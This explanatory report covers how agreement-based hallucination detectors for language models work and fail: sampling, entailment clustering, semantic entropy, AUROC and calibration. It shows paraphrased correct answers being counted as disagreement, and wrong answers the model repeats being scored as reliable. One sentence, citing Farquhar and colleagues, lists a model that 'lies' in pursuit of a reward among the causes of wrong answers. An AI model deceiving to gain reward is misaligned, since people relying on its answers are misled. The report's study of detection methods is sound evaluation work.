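# How agreement-based hallucination detectors fail: paraphrased correct answers scored as disagreement, and repeated errors scored as reliable

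## How does a detector turn repeated answers into a reliability score?

A large language model generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement in that text that is false or that the model's source material does not support. Agreement-based detectors look for hallucinations by putting the same question to the model several times and treating agreement among the answers as a sign that the answers are correct. They do not consult an encyclopedia, a search engine or a human expert.

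Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is simple, works on models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and catches many errors. But a detector can mistake different wordings of one correct answer for disagreement, and it can pass a wrong answer because the model gives it every time. Both failures arise from the way a detector normally draws answers, compares them, and turns the comparisons into a number.

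### Drawing the answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one to add to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Sampling picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. "Sampled answers" here means several answers that one model generates for the same question by sampling.

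A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

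*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why the spread of answers is useful. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data included the name many times is likely to put a high probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread over many professions, so the word the model produces is close to a guess. The model's probabilities would show this difference directly, but ChatGPT, for one, did not expose them at the time. Repeated sampling gives a rough estimate of them from the text alone.

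Even with full access to the model, a detector would still need to compare answers, because the model assigns probabilities to strings of words rather than to meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model splitting its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in any way that matters to the person asking.

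Agreement depends on the sampling temperature as well as the model. At a temperature near zero, any model will repeat its answer to almost any question. Kuhn and colleagues found that a higher temperature made the samples more varied but less accurate, and their detector worked best at an intermediate setting of 0.5. The same research group later used a temperature of 1.

Sampling many answers and looking for a consensus began as a way to improve accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested treating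 a low share as a warning that the model is unsure.

Wang and colleagues used problems whose answers were easy to compare. A short script extracted whatever followed the words "The answer is", so two answers of 18 could be matched directly. They noted that extending the method to open-ended text would require a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Much of the later work on detectors has been an attempt to develop such a measure.

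### The comparison step

The comparison step decides whether two sampled answers say the same thing. Ten samples make 45 pairs.

The crudest approach counts shared words. Rouge-L, a standard measure, scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, allowing gaps. Kuhn and colleagues used its average over all pairs of samples as a baseline. Rouge-L can score contradictory answers as more alike than answers that agree. For example, "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" score 0.75 because they share three of their four words, while "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra" score 0.40.

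Embedding methods use a separate model to convert each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings lie close together. They then measure the distance or angle between the vectors. This handles paraphrase better than comparing words does, but two answers can be related without meaning the same thing. The result is also a matter of degree, so someone has to choose how close two answers must be to count as agreeing.

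Kuhn and colleagues used a stricter criterion, under which two answers are semantically equivalent if each entails, or implies, the other. An entailment model (also called an NLI model, for natural language inference) takes two texts and classifies the first as implying the second, contradicting it, or being neutral towards it. The program attaches the question to both answers, since the single word "Paris" implies nothing on its own, and runs the model in both directions. The answers match only if both results are "entailment".

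The program builds clusters from these verdicts. It takes the samples one at a time and compares each with a single member of every existing cluster. A sample joins the cluster it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none. Checking only one member per cluster saves many comparisons, but it assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but a classifier's verdicts may not be.

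SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, checks a long response rather than a short answer. They had GPT-3 write encyclopedia-style passages about people, with one main response at temperature 0 and 20 further samples at temperature 1. For each sentence of the main response, the method measures how well each of the other samples supports it. In one variant, a language model judges whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average over the samples is the sentence's inconsistency score. A sentence that gets "yes" for 15 of the 20 samples and "no" for the other 5 therefore scores 0.25. The other four variants instead use embedding similarity, automatically generated quiz questions, an entailment model, or a small word-frequency model fitted to the samples. The method forms no clusters, since it never compares the extra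 samples with each other.

### The scoring step

The scoring step turns the comparisons into one number. The simplest choice is the majority share, the fraction of samples in the largest cluster. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes it as the most common metric. The number of clusters alone also carries some information. With ten samples per question from a trivia dataset, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.89 clusters when the model had answered correctly and 3.89 when it had not.

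Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the clusters. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the sampled answers over clusters of meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave it a discrete form that needs nothing except the answers themselves. If there are M samples, and n_k of them fall in cluster k, then

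$$SE = -\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{M}\,\ln\frac{n_k}{M}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Ten samples in a single cluster give an entropy of 0. Ten samples in ten separate clusters give ln 10, about 2.30, which is the most that ten samples can produce. A split of seven, two and one gives

$$0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.80$$

The original form of semantic entropy weights each answer by the probability the model assigned it, while the discrete form counts every sample equally. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. Kuhn and colleagues give an example of how clustering changes the entropy. Suppose the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but 0.33 if the first two share a cluster.

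Majority share and entropy usually rank questions the same way, but they can disagree. An even split of five and five has an entropy of 0.69 and a majority share of 0.5. The seven-two-one split has a higher entropy, 0.80, and also a higher majority share, 0.7, so it is riskier by entropy but safer by majority share. The rankings differ because entropy rises with the number of rival answers, while majority share depends only on how often the most common answer appears.

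Some detectors convert entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1. *CaliDist* (2026) describes one rule that divides the entropy by its largest possible value for the number of distinct answers found and subtracts the result from one. The seven-two-one split gets a confidence of 0.27. An even split gets zero whether it is between two answers or ten, so the conversion loses the difference in entropy between those cases.

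Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question. OATML, the Oxford research group behind both semantic entropy papers, recommends about five in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and estimates that the whole process, including comparisons, takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. A small sample can easily miss a meaning that the model produces only rarely.

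These methods from 2023 and 2024 are now reference points in a much larger field. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers on measuring uncertainty in language models and groups the meaning-based methods by how they represent meaning. Some still cluster the answers. Others draw a graph in which each answer is a point and each link has a graded score, so that partial or one-way implication doesn't have to be reduced to yes or no. Others place the answers in an embedding space and measure how widely they scatter. A last group has the model state its own confidence, in words or as a percentage, instead of comparing answers. The survey also covers methods that use token probabilities or the model's internal activations.

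### One question in four cases

A detector samples ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", clusters them by two-way entailment and computes a score. The correct answer is Canberra. The samples below are invented, but each row shows a kind of outcome that occurs in practice.

| Case | Ten sampled answers | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
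| Correct and agreeing | Ten say "Canberra" | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Correct but split by wording | Seven say "Canberra"; two say "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory"; one says "Canberra, a planned city founded in 1913" | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Wrong and varying | Seven say "Sydney"; two say "Melbourne"; one says "Canberra" | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Wrong and agreeing | Ten say "Sydney" | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

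The detector works when the samples are correct and agree, or when they are wrong and vary. But it gives correct answers that differ in wording the same score as wrong answers that differ in content, and it gives ten repetitions of "Sydney" the same score as ten repetitions of "Canberra". The scoring step receives only cluster sizes, so no threshold or formula applied to those sizes can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones in either case.

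When correct answers are split by wording, the comparison step has made a mistake. Here it produces a false split because the longer answers imply the short one but the short one does not imply the longer ones. A better comparison could in principle fix this. When all ten sampled answers are "Sydney", the comparison step is right that they agree, and the error is already in the answers. This is a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives in all or nearly all of its samples. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) states that agreement can be high and wrong only when errors concentrate on one particular wrong answer instead of scattering over many.

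A comparison step can also make the opposite error, a false merge, by putting answers with different content into one cluster. This makes the model look more certain than it is. The Oxford group found a case where their system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to the question of what encephalitis inflames.

### Grading a detector

Researchers mostly grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A detector that always gives wrong answers higher risk scores than correct ones has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

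The four cases can be treated as a small test set of four different questions. Two answers are wrong, with entropies of 0.80 and 0, and two are correct, with entropies of 0 and 0.80. Of the four ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one, one gives the wrong answer the higher entropy, as it should, one gives it the lower entropy, and two are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, no better than chance. If the correct answers in different wordings were counted as agreeing, their entropy would fall to 0 and the AUROC would rise to 0.75. Better comparison of the answers could not raise it further, because the repeated "Sydney" also has an entropy of 0 and would still tie with the correct answers.

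Real test sets contain the four cases in very different proportions, and those proportions affect the result. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for an entropy computed from the exact wording. An AUROC of 0.790 means that semantic entropy is higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen correct one about 79% of the time.

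AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how far to trust any single score. That depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A detector that uses the majority share as its confidence is well calibrated when about 70% of the answers with a share of 0.7 are correct, and nearly all of those with a share of 1. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) applies to majority-vote methods. To compute this error, answers are grouped by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each group are averaged, weighted by group size. If 100 questions all get a majority share of 1 and the model is right on 80 of them, the gap for that group is 0.20, all of it due to unanimous wrong answers.

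A detector can be well calibrated but bad at ranking answers, or the reverse. Liang and colleagues observe that a program that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, has a calibration error of zero but can't tell good answers from bad. Of the 146 papers in their survey that test whether a score predicts correctness, 81 report only ranking measures such as AUROC. A user who sees "90% confident" on a screen needs that figure to be calibrated, but for many methods nobody has published calibration results.

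### What semantic entropy was for

Farquhar and colleagues themselves aimed their detector only at what they call confabulations, which excludes wrong answers that a model repeats consistently. A confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D, in response to identical instructions. In this report's terms, such a wrong answer is an inconsistent error.

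Farquhar and his colleagues distinguish confabulations from wrong answers with other causes: training on erroneous data such as common misconceptions, a model that "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. They argue that these can all look like confabulation from the outside but come from different mechanisms and need separate treatment. Their paper states that the method does not guarantee factuality. In *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford press release that accompanied the paper, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

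*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) still lists hallucinations that recur in every sample among the errors that consistency methods may miss. Liang and colleagues' survey gives an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result.

The 2024 paper's evaluation did not separate arbitrary errors from systematic ones. It counted every wrong answer, including systematic errors that the method was not designed to find, so Farquhar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also inferred that arbitrary errors must make up a large part of all errors, because a method aimed only at arbitrary errors beat methods that can detect other kinds too. That inference is sensible for the models they tested, which for these question-answering results were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral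 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. It is much weaker for a newer model that has stopped guessing on most of those questions, because repeated errors could well make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

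## Why does a detector count two wordings of one answer as disagreement?

Detectors compare answers by testing something easy to compute, such as whether two texts share words or whether each implies the other. No standard comparison directly tests whether they give the same answer to a question. Two good answers can therefore agree on what the question asked but fail these tests, and the detector wrongly counts them as disagreeing.

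### Words and probabilities

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give the example of "London is the biggest city in the UK" and "The largest city in the UK is London". Each sentence has eight words, and the longest sequence they share in order is five words, "the city in the UK", so their Rouge-L score is only 0.63. Rouge-L gives every word the same weight, although only "London" is the answer.

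Token probabilities have a similar weakness because they apply to strings of words rather than meanings. If a model has N equally likely phrasings of one answer, the entropy over exact strings is ln N. Four phrasings therefore give 1.39 nats of apparent uncertainty, even though the model always gives the same answer.

The entropy over strings equals the entropy over meanings plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning. In Kuhn and colleagues' example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", 0.62 of the 0.94 nats came from the two ways of saying Paris. Clustering by meaning removes the wording part, but only where the comparison step recognises that answers are equivalent.

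### When one answer says more than the other

Two-way entailment is a strict test. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that a "neutral" result in either direction is enough for two answers to be counted as different. Any extra detail in one answer can produce this result.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. One correct answer is "Charles Darwin." A longer one names Darwin and adds that the book was published in 1859. The short answer doesn't imply the publication date, so the two answers go into separate clusters.

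Hoche and colleagues built 1,000 such pairs by taking the shortest and longest correct answers from 20 samples per question. The entailment model gave these pairs an entailment probability of only 0.29, averaged over both directions. Because they chose the extremes of length, the figure shows how badly the test handles a large difference in length, not how often such pairs occur in ordinary sampling.

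Smaller differences can be enough. Grewal and colleagues list three pairs that DeBERTa, a widely used entailment model, refused to match:

- On what mitochondria do, one answer says they produce energy for the cells, and the other that they provide energy to cells "in the body".
- On what mammals have in common, one answer adds "like humans and dogs".
- On what happens to heated ice, both answers have it melting and then boiling, but they mention the steps in a different order.

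Grewal and colleagues call the test overly sensitive, though some of these verdicts are logically defensible. The classifier tests for strict implication, and the texts fail that test. "In the body" does narrow the claim, and one of the mammal answers has "hair or fur" where the other has only "hair". But a detector needs a different test, because both wordings give the same answer to someone who asked what mitochondria do.

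The extra material may also be false. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. When they asked for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details, such as a wrong region or a made-up history. The entropy was near its maximum. The high score reflected real fabrication, but a user relying on it would have distrusted a correct answer to the question they asked. Pishehvar and colleagues addressed this by extracting a short answer from each sample and clustering only those answers.

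Extra detail is one of several causes. *Answer Consolidation* (2022) examines 50 pairs of equivalent answers that a classifier had wrongly classified as different, 42 of them unambiguous. Of those 42 pairs, 57.1% used different words for the same thing. Another 23.8% could be matched only with common sense or knowledge about an entity, such as that "Bombay" and "Mumbai" are the same city. In 16.7%, one answer implied the other, and the remaining 2.4% involved spelling errors. The sample is small and includes open-ended questions, such as what makes successful people different from average ones, so the proportions may not hold for factual trivia.

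### Missing questions and unfamiliar text

The way a detector attaches the question to each answer can cause false splits. Pishehvar and colleagues first wrapped each answer in a template with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". The template didn't resemble the text in MNLI, the large collection of human-labelled sentence pairs used to train their entailment model. The model's entailment probabilities dropped so far that even nearly identical answers failed to match. Removing the template fixed this but also removed the context it supplied. Farquhar and colleagues instead joined the question and answer without labels when they used DeBERTa.

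Single words and names are also rare in these classifiers' training data, which consists mostly of pairs of full sentences. Hoche and colleagues paired 1,000 correct full-sentence answers with the bare name or phrase the dataset lists as the reference answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris". The average entailment score was 0.27, slightly lower than for the pairs of very different length.

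### Numbers, dates and order

An entailment model often fails to match "20" with "twenty", according to Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. Dates are worse, because the model struggles to match the same date in different formats and also often matches different dates that are close, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". Lamb and colleagues don't report how often either error occurs.

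They convert number words to digits, and dates to a standard year-month-day form, before comparing answers. That removes most of the problem for answers a program can parse. It can't settle every case, since 03/04/1988 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States.

The clustering procedure can make a missed match worse because it checks each new sample against only one member of each cluster, so the entropy can depend on the order of sampling. Suppose the classifier matches a short answer with a medium one, and the medium one with a long one, but not the short one with the long one. If the medium answer comes first, all three share a cluster and the entropy is 0. If the short answer comes first, the medium one joins its cluster, the long one starts a new cluster, and the entropy is 0.64.

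### Differences in wording, in detail and in the answer itself

Some splits between correct answers are not mistakes by the comparison step. The table shows four invented sets of ten samples, each of which a detector might split six to four. The entropy is the same every time:

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.67$$

| Question | Six samples | Four samples | Source of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
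| How many milk teeth does a child have? | "20" | "Twenty" | Wording |
| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | "On 1 October 1998" | "In 1998" | Level of detail |
| Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | "The Royalists" | "The Parliamentarians" | The question allows either answer |
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Four samples are wrong |

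All ten answers are correct in each of the first three rows, yet these rows get the same score as the last row, which has six correct answers and four wrong ones. Majority share doesn't distinguish them either, since it is 0.6 in every row.

Only the split between "20" and "Twenty" is a plain comparison error. Anyone asking about milk teeth would want those counted as the same answer, so a better comparison could group them without any information about the person asking.

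Farquhar and colleagues present the BSkyB question as a case where their own method fails. Of the three sampled answers they show, one gives the year and two give the full date. The clustering separated the year from the full dates, and semantic entropy wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation. The older entropy measure, computed from exact wording, classified the answer correctly. Farquhar and colleagues write that the difference between the day and the year is probably irrelevant here, but that separating them would have been correct in some contexts.

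Whether the split is an error therefore depends on what the asker needs. Someone writing a short history of British television may need only the year, while a lawyer checking when a contract took effect needs the day. Yona (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, makes the same point about Barack Obama's date of birth, for which "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* (2000) had already noted that George Washington was born in Virginia, in the United States and on Earth, but that only the first is a useful answer. It adds that asking when Washington lived may call for a different level of detail from asking when he died.

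Sampled answers can also agree at one level of detail and conflict at another. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) illustrates this with samples that give different birthdays for Albert Einstein but all place his birth in 1879. If ten samples named ten different days in that year, the entropy would be 2.30 nats for the day and 0 for the year. Both figures would be right, but a detector that reports only the first hides the model's consistency about the year.

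Ellinger and Groh use this partial agreement to train a model. They sample 20 answers, find the most precise value that at least 16 of them support, and train the model to give it. The method needs a known hierarchy, such as day, month and year or city, region and country, and many kinds of answer don't have one ready to use.

The Civil War question is a different problem, because the Royalists and the Parliamentarians are different answers and belong in different clusters. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how such questions affect detectors. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 methods on five models. Their score measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers,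 with 0 for withholding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several correct answers. All 16 methods did worse when there were several correct answers. The drop comes from models spreading their probability over the valid answers, not from harder questions, since the models were about equally accurate on both versions. With N equally likely valid answers, the entropy is again ln N, however well the model knows the subject. The method that asks the model to state its confidence had the largest drop, from 0.611 to 0.262.

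Vague questions instead made the uncertainty scores too low, because the models usually stuck to one interpretation and answered it consistently. *MAQA* (2024), the source of the questions that Goloburda and colleagues rewrote, also reports that AUROC fell more on questions with several correct answers than on ambiguous ones.

A detector can't handle questions like the Civil War one by comparing two answers at a time, because the comparison doesn't show whether the question accepts several answers. Hoche and colleagues train a replacement comparison model by treating all correct answers to a question as equivalent. This is safe for questions about capital cities, but not for questions that accept several different answers.

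### Why a looser test produces false merges

Accepting a weaker match reduces false splits, but it also joins more answers that differ in meaning, because the scores of equivalent pairs and different pairs overlap.

Embedding models can rate contradictory answers as more similar than equivalent ones. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and had a language model change only the key fact, such as crediting *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin. A general-purpose embedding model gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91, but gave an average of 0.36 to equivalent pairs in which one answer was a full sentence and the other a bare name. A threshold low enough to group a typical equivalent pair of that kind would also group a typical contradictory pair. Even with an embedding model trained specifically to compare answers, lowering the threshold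 from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced AUROC from 0.751 to 0.656.

Entailment tests can be loosened too. For facts taken from longer biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. They did this because DeBERTa missed more matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The looser rule joins "1998" with "1 October 1998", as most askers would want, but it also joins "1998" with "5 March 1998". When later samples are compared only with a cluster's first sample, the order matters. If the first sample says "1998", both full dates join it, and the entropy is 0 even though the model has given two conflicting dates. If a full date comes first, the conflicting date starts its own cluster.

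Grewal and colleagues offer a rough measure of the exchange. Their method drops clustering and averages the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. They compared it with semantic entropy on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, with each method at its own best threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 78% | 26% |
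| Semantic entropy | 65% | 17% |

Grewal and colleagues conclude that the gain outweighs the loss, and their method has the higher AUROC. But a user who sees only the answers that pass gets a less reliable set. If half of the model's answers were correct, 25% of those passed by embedding similarity would be wrong, against 20% for semantic entropy. The other two models they tested, Phi 3.5 and Mistral 7B, show the same pattern. Part of the difference may come from where each threshold fell. Some of the wrong answers that passed were probably repeated errors, which no comparison of answers could have caught.

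For very short answers, even a standard entailment test may treat different answers as the same. *Anchor and Check* (2026) first compares answers by exact match after standardizing their format. This counts every paraphrase as a different answer, but switching to a small entailment model lowered AUROC for every agreement-based method on two sets of factual questions, by 0.011 to 0.026. In a check of 200 pairs that the model had judged equivalent, 8% were clearly not equivalent. The paper doesn't test whether those mistaken matches caused the drop.

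False merges dominate on computer code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) applies entailment clustering to programs written by language models, which are even further from the classifier's training data than single names. For over 80% of the Python and SQL prompts, all the sampled programs ended up in one cluster, so semantic entropy was zero. As a result, it separated working code from broken code little better than chance.

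## How often are equivalent answers split, and can better comparison prevent it?

In most checks against human judgement, entailment clustering is 92% to 95% accurate on short factual answers. Even at that accuracy, a detector can wrongly report disagreement, because it makes many comparisons per question and one false split is enough to make a set of equivalent answers look divided. Better comparison prevents many of these splits and raises AUROC substantially, but it doesn't help detect a wrong answer that the model repeats.

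### Checks against human judgement

Kuhn and colleagues believed they were the first to compare answers by two-way entailment, so they checked the classifier by hand. For each of two question sets, they labelled whether the answers in 300 samples from a 13-billion-parameter model meant the same thing. The classifier matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, whose questions concern a supplied passage. The paper's appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA, which is probably right, since 286 out of 300 is 95.3% and no whole number out of 300 gives 95.5%. With so few labels, sampling error alone is two to three percentage points either way.

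The classifier did much worse on text sampled at a high temperature. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and found 61% correct. Many of those answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, with no clear meaning to compare.

Lamb and colleagues checked how accurately a larger DeBERTa entailment model had clustered short factual answers. They checked the clusters first with the language model Claude 4.5 and then by hand, and found them about 94% accurate. Most of the errors were differently worded refusals to answer that had been wrongly put in separate clusters. These splits do little harm if the grader counts a refusal as a wrong answer, because wrong answers should have high entropy and the splits raise it.

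Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, cite the 94% as a result for clustering by a language-model judge, the method they use. But the clusters in that audit came from an entailment model, so the figure doesn't show how accurate a judge is.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* tests a judge alongside other methods. Its test set, POTATO, has 131 questions that each have more than one correct answer, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person grouped the answers by meaning. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with that person.

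| Method | Answers had several meanings | All answers had one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (DeBERTaV3) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge of entailment | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embedding clusters, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embedding clusters, radius 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Embedding clusters, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

When all the answers mean the same thing, every disagreement is a false split. In the last column, the entailment model seems to have split 11% of equivalent pairs and the judge 20%. These percentages are calculated from the finished clusters, so they are not error rates for single comparisons. If one answer out of 100 is wrongly placed in its own cluster, 99 pairs are split, and six such answers would produce a rate of about 12%.

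The last column is also odd because agreement on single-meaning questions drops at the widest radius. A wider radius should merge more answers and so raise agreement. The column may not contain exactly what its heading indicates, so I would not rely much on the 11% and 20%.

The judge had no clear advantage in the test. The entailment model did better on pairs of answers, and the judge did better on normalized mutual information, another standard measure of how well two groupings match. The paper calls the two roughly similar and uses the entailment model because it costs less.

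A detector's score depends on the whole set of answers, and accuracy on whole sets can be much lower. For *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about images, two experts gave confidence scores to 100 lists of five answers, based on how the answers in each list grouped by meaning, and settled their differences by discussion. A language-model judge gave the same score for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%.

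### From one comparison to a whole set

Suppose ten sampled answers all agree. The usual clustering procedure compares each of the other nine with the first, and one wrong verdict of "different" starts a second cluster. If each comparison has a probability p of a false split, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is

$$1-(1-p)^9$$

For p = 0.05 this is 0.37, so a comparison step that correctly matches 95% of equivalent pairs would still break more than a third of the unanimous sets. The proportion rises with the number of samples:

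| Probability of a false split per comparison | Five samples | Ten samples | Twenty samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 37% | 62% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 61% | 86% |

The independence assumption is doubtful because all nine comparisons involve the same first answer. If that answer is unusually long, most of them may fail together. Samples with identical wording also get identical verdicts. With an average error rate of 5%, the share of broken sets of ten could be as low as 5%, if all the errors fall in the same sets, or as high as 45%, if no set has more than one. The 37% illustrates how errors add up, and the real share could easily be lower.

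The accuracies from the hand checks can't simply replace p in the formula either, because they count false splits and false merges together. An accuracy of 92.7% on 300 samples means 22 errors, and Kuhn and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind. With, for example, 200 equivalent pairs and 100 non-equivalent ones, the false-split rate would be 11% if all the errors were false splits. If they were all false merges, the false-split rate would be zero and the false-merge rate 22%.

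The 66% for lists of five is consistent with this arithmetic, since four independent comparisons, each 90% accurate, would all be right 66% of the time. But the match may be a coincidence, because the judge didn't necessarily work through the lists pair by pair.

The effect of splitting a set of equivalent answers depends on how the detector uses the score. If one of ten equivalent answers is counted as different, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33 and the majority share falls from 1 to 0.9. Most wrong answers that vary from sample to sample have higher entropy, so the correct answer still ranks as safer and AUROC falls only slightly. But a system that accepts only unanimous answers will reject every split set.

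### A comparison model trained for the job

Comparing answers by meaning instead of exact wording removes a good part of the problem. In the 2024 evaluation by Farquhar and colleagues, it raised the average AUROC from 0.691 to 0.790. Farquhar and colleagues also found that swapping one ready-made comparison tool for another made little further difference.

Hoche and colleagues argue that this happens because all the ready-made comparison tools perform the wrong task. They point out that most research on detectors has produced new scoring formulas but borrowed the comparison step from elsewhere. To show what goes wrong, they ran four tests on answers to NQ-Open questions. The three described in the previous section used answers of very different lengths, full sentences paired with bare names, and answers with the key fact changed.

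The fourth looked at the answering model's own activations, which some detectors use as embeddings. Hoche and colleagues found 491 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer that end in the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". The paired answers' activations at the last word had an average similarity of 0.87, apparently because they depend more on the shared ending than on the name.

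Hoche and colleagues then trained a replacement and ran it on the same pairs:

| Pair of answers | Desired score | Ready-made tool | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answer | High | 0.29 (entailment) | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare name | High | 0.27 (entailment) | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and the same answer with a wrong fact | Low | 0.91 (general embedding) | 0.45 |
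| Correct and wrong answers with the same ending | Low | 0.87 (model's activations) | 0.35 |

The average scores now fall on the right side of 0.5, at 0.57 for sentence-and-name pairs and 0.45 for contradictory pairs. That gap is narrow, so some individual pairs must still be on the wrong side. The test pairs also come from the same dataset as the training data, though from a different part of it.

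The replacement is an encoder, a model that turns text into a vector. It encodes the question and one answer together, and the similarity of two answers is the inner product of their vectors. Including the question lets the encoder give more weight to the words that answer it.

The training data cost no human labelling of equivalence. Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions, and a larger language model marked each answer right or wrong against the reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example then consists of two right answers and a wrong answer to the same question. Training reduces the loss

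$$\max(0,\; s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{right}}+0.2)$$

where s_right is the similarity between the two right answers and s_wrong is the similarity between a right answer and the wrong one. The loss reaches zero once the right pair is more similar than the mixed pair by at least 0.2. With similarities of 0.36 for the right pair and 0.91 for the mixed pair, it would be 0.75. With 0.80 and 0.45, it would be zero.

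The choice of wrong answers turns out to be important. Hoche and colleagues report the average AUROC of a detector that measures how widely the vectors spread:

- 0.679 with the encoder before training
- 0.650 after training only on pairs of right answers
- 0.705 after training with contrasting answers taken from other questions
- 0.759 after training with wrong answers to the same question

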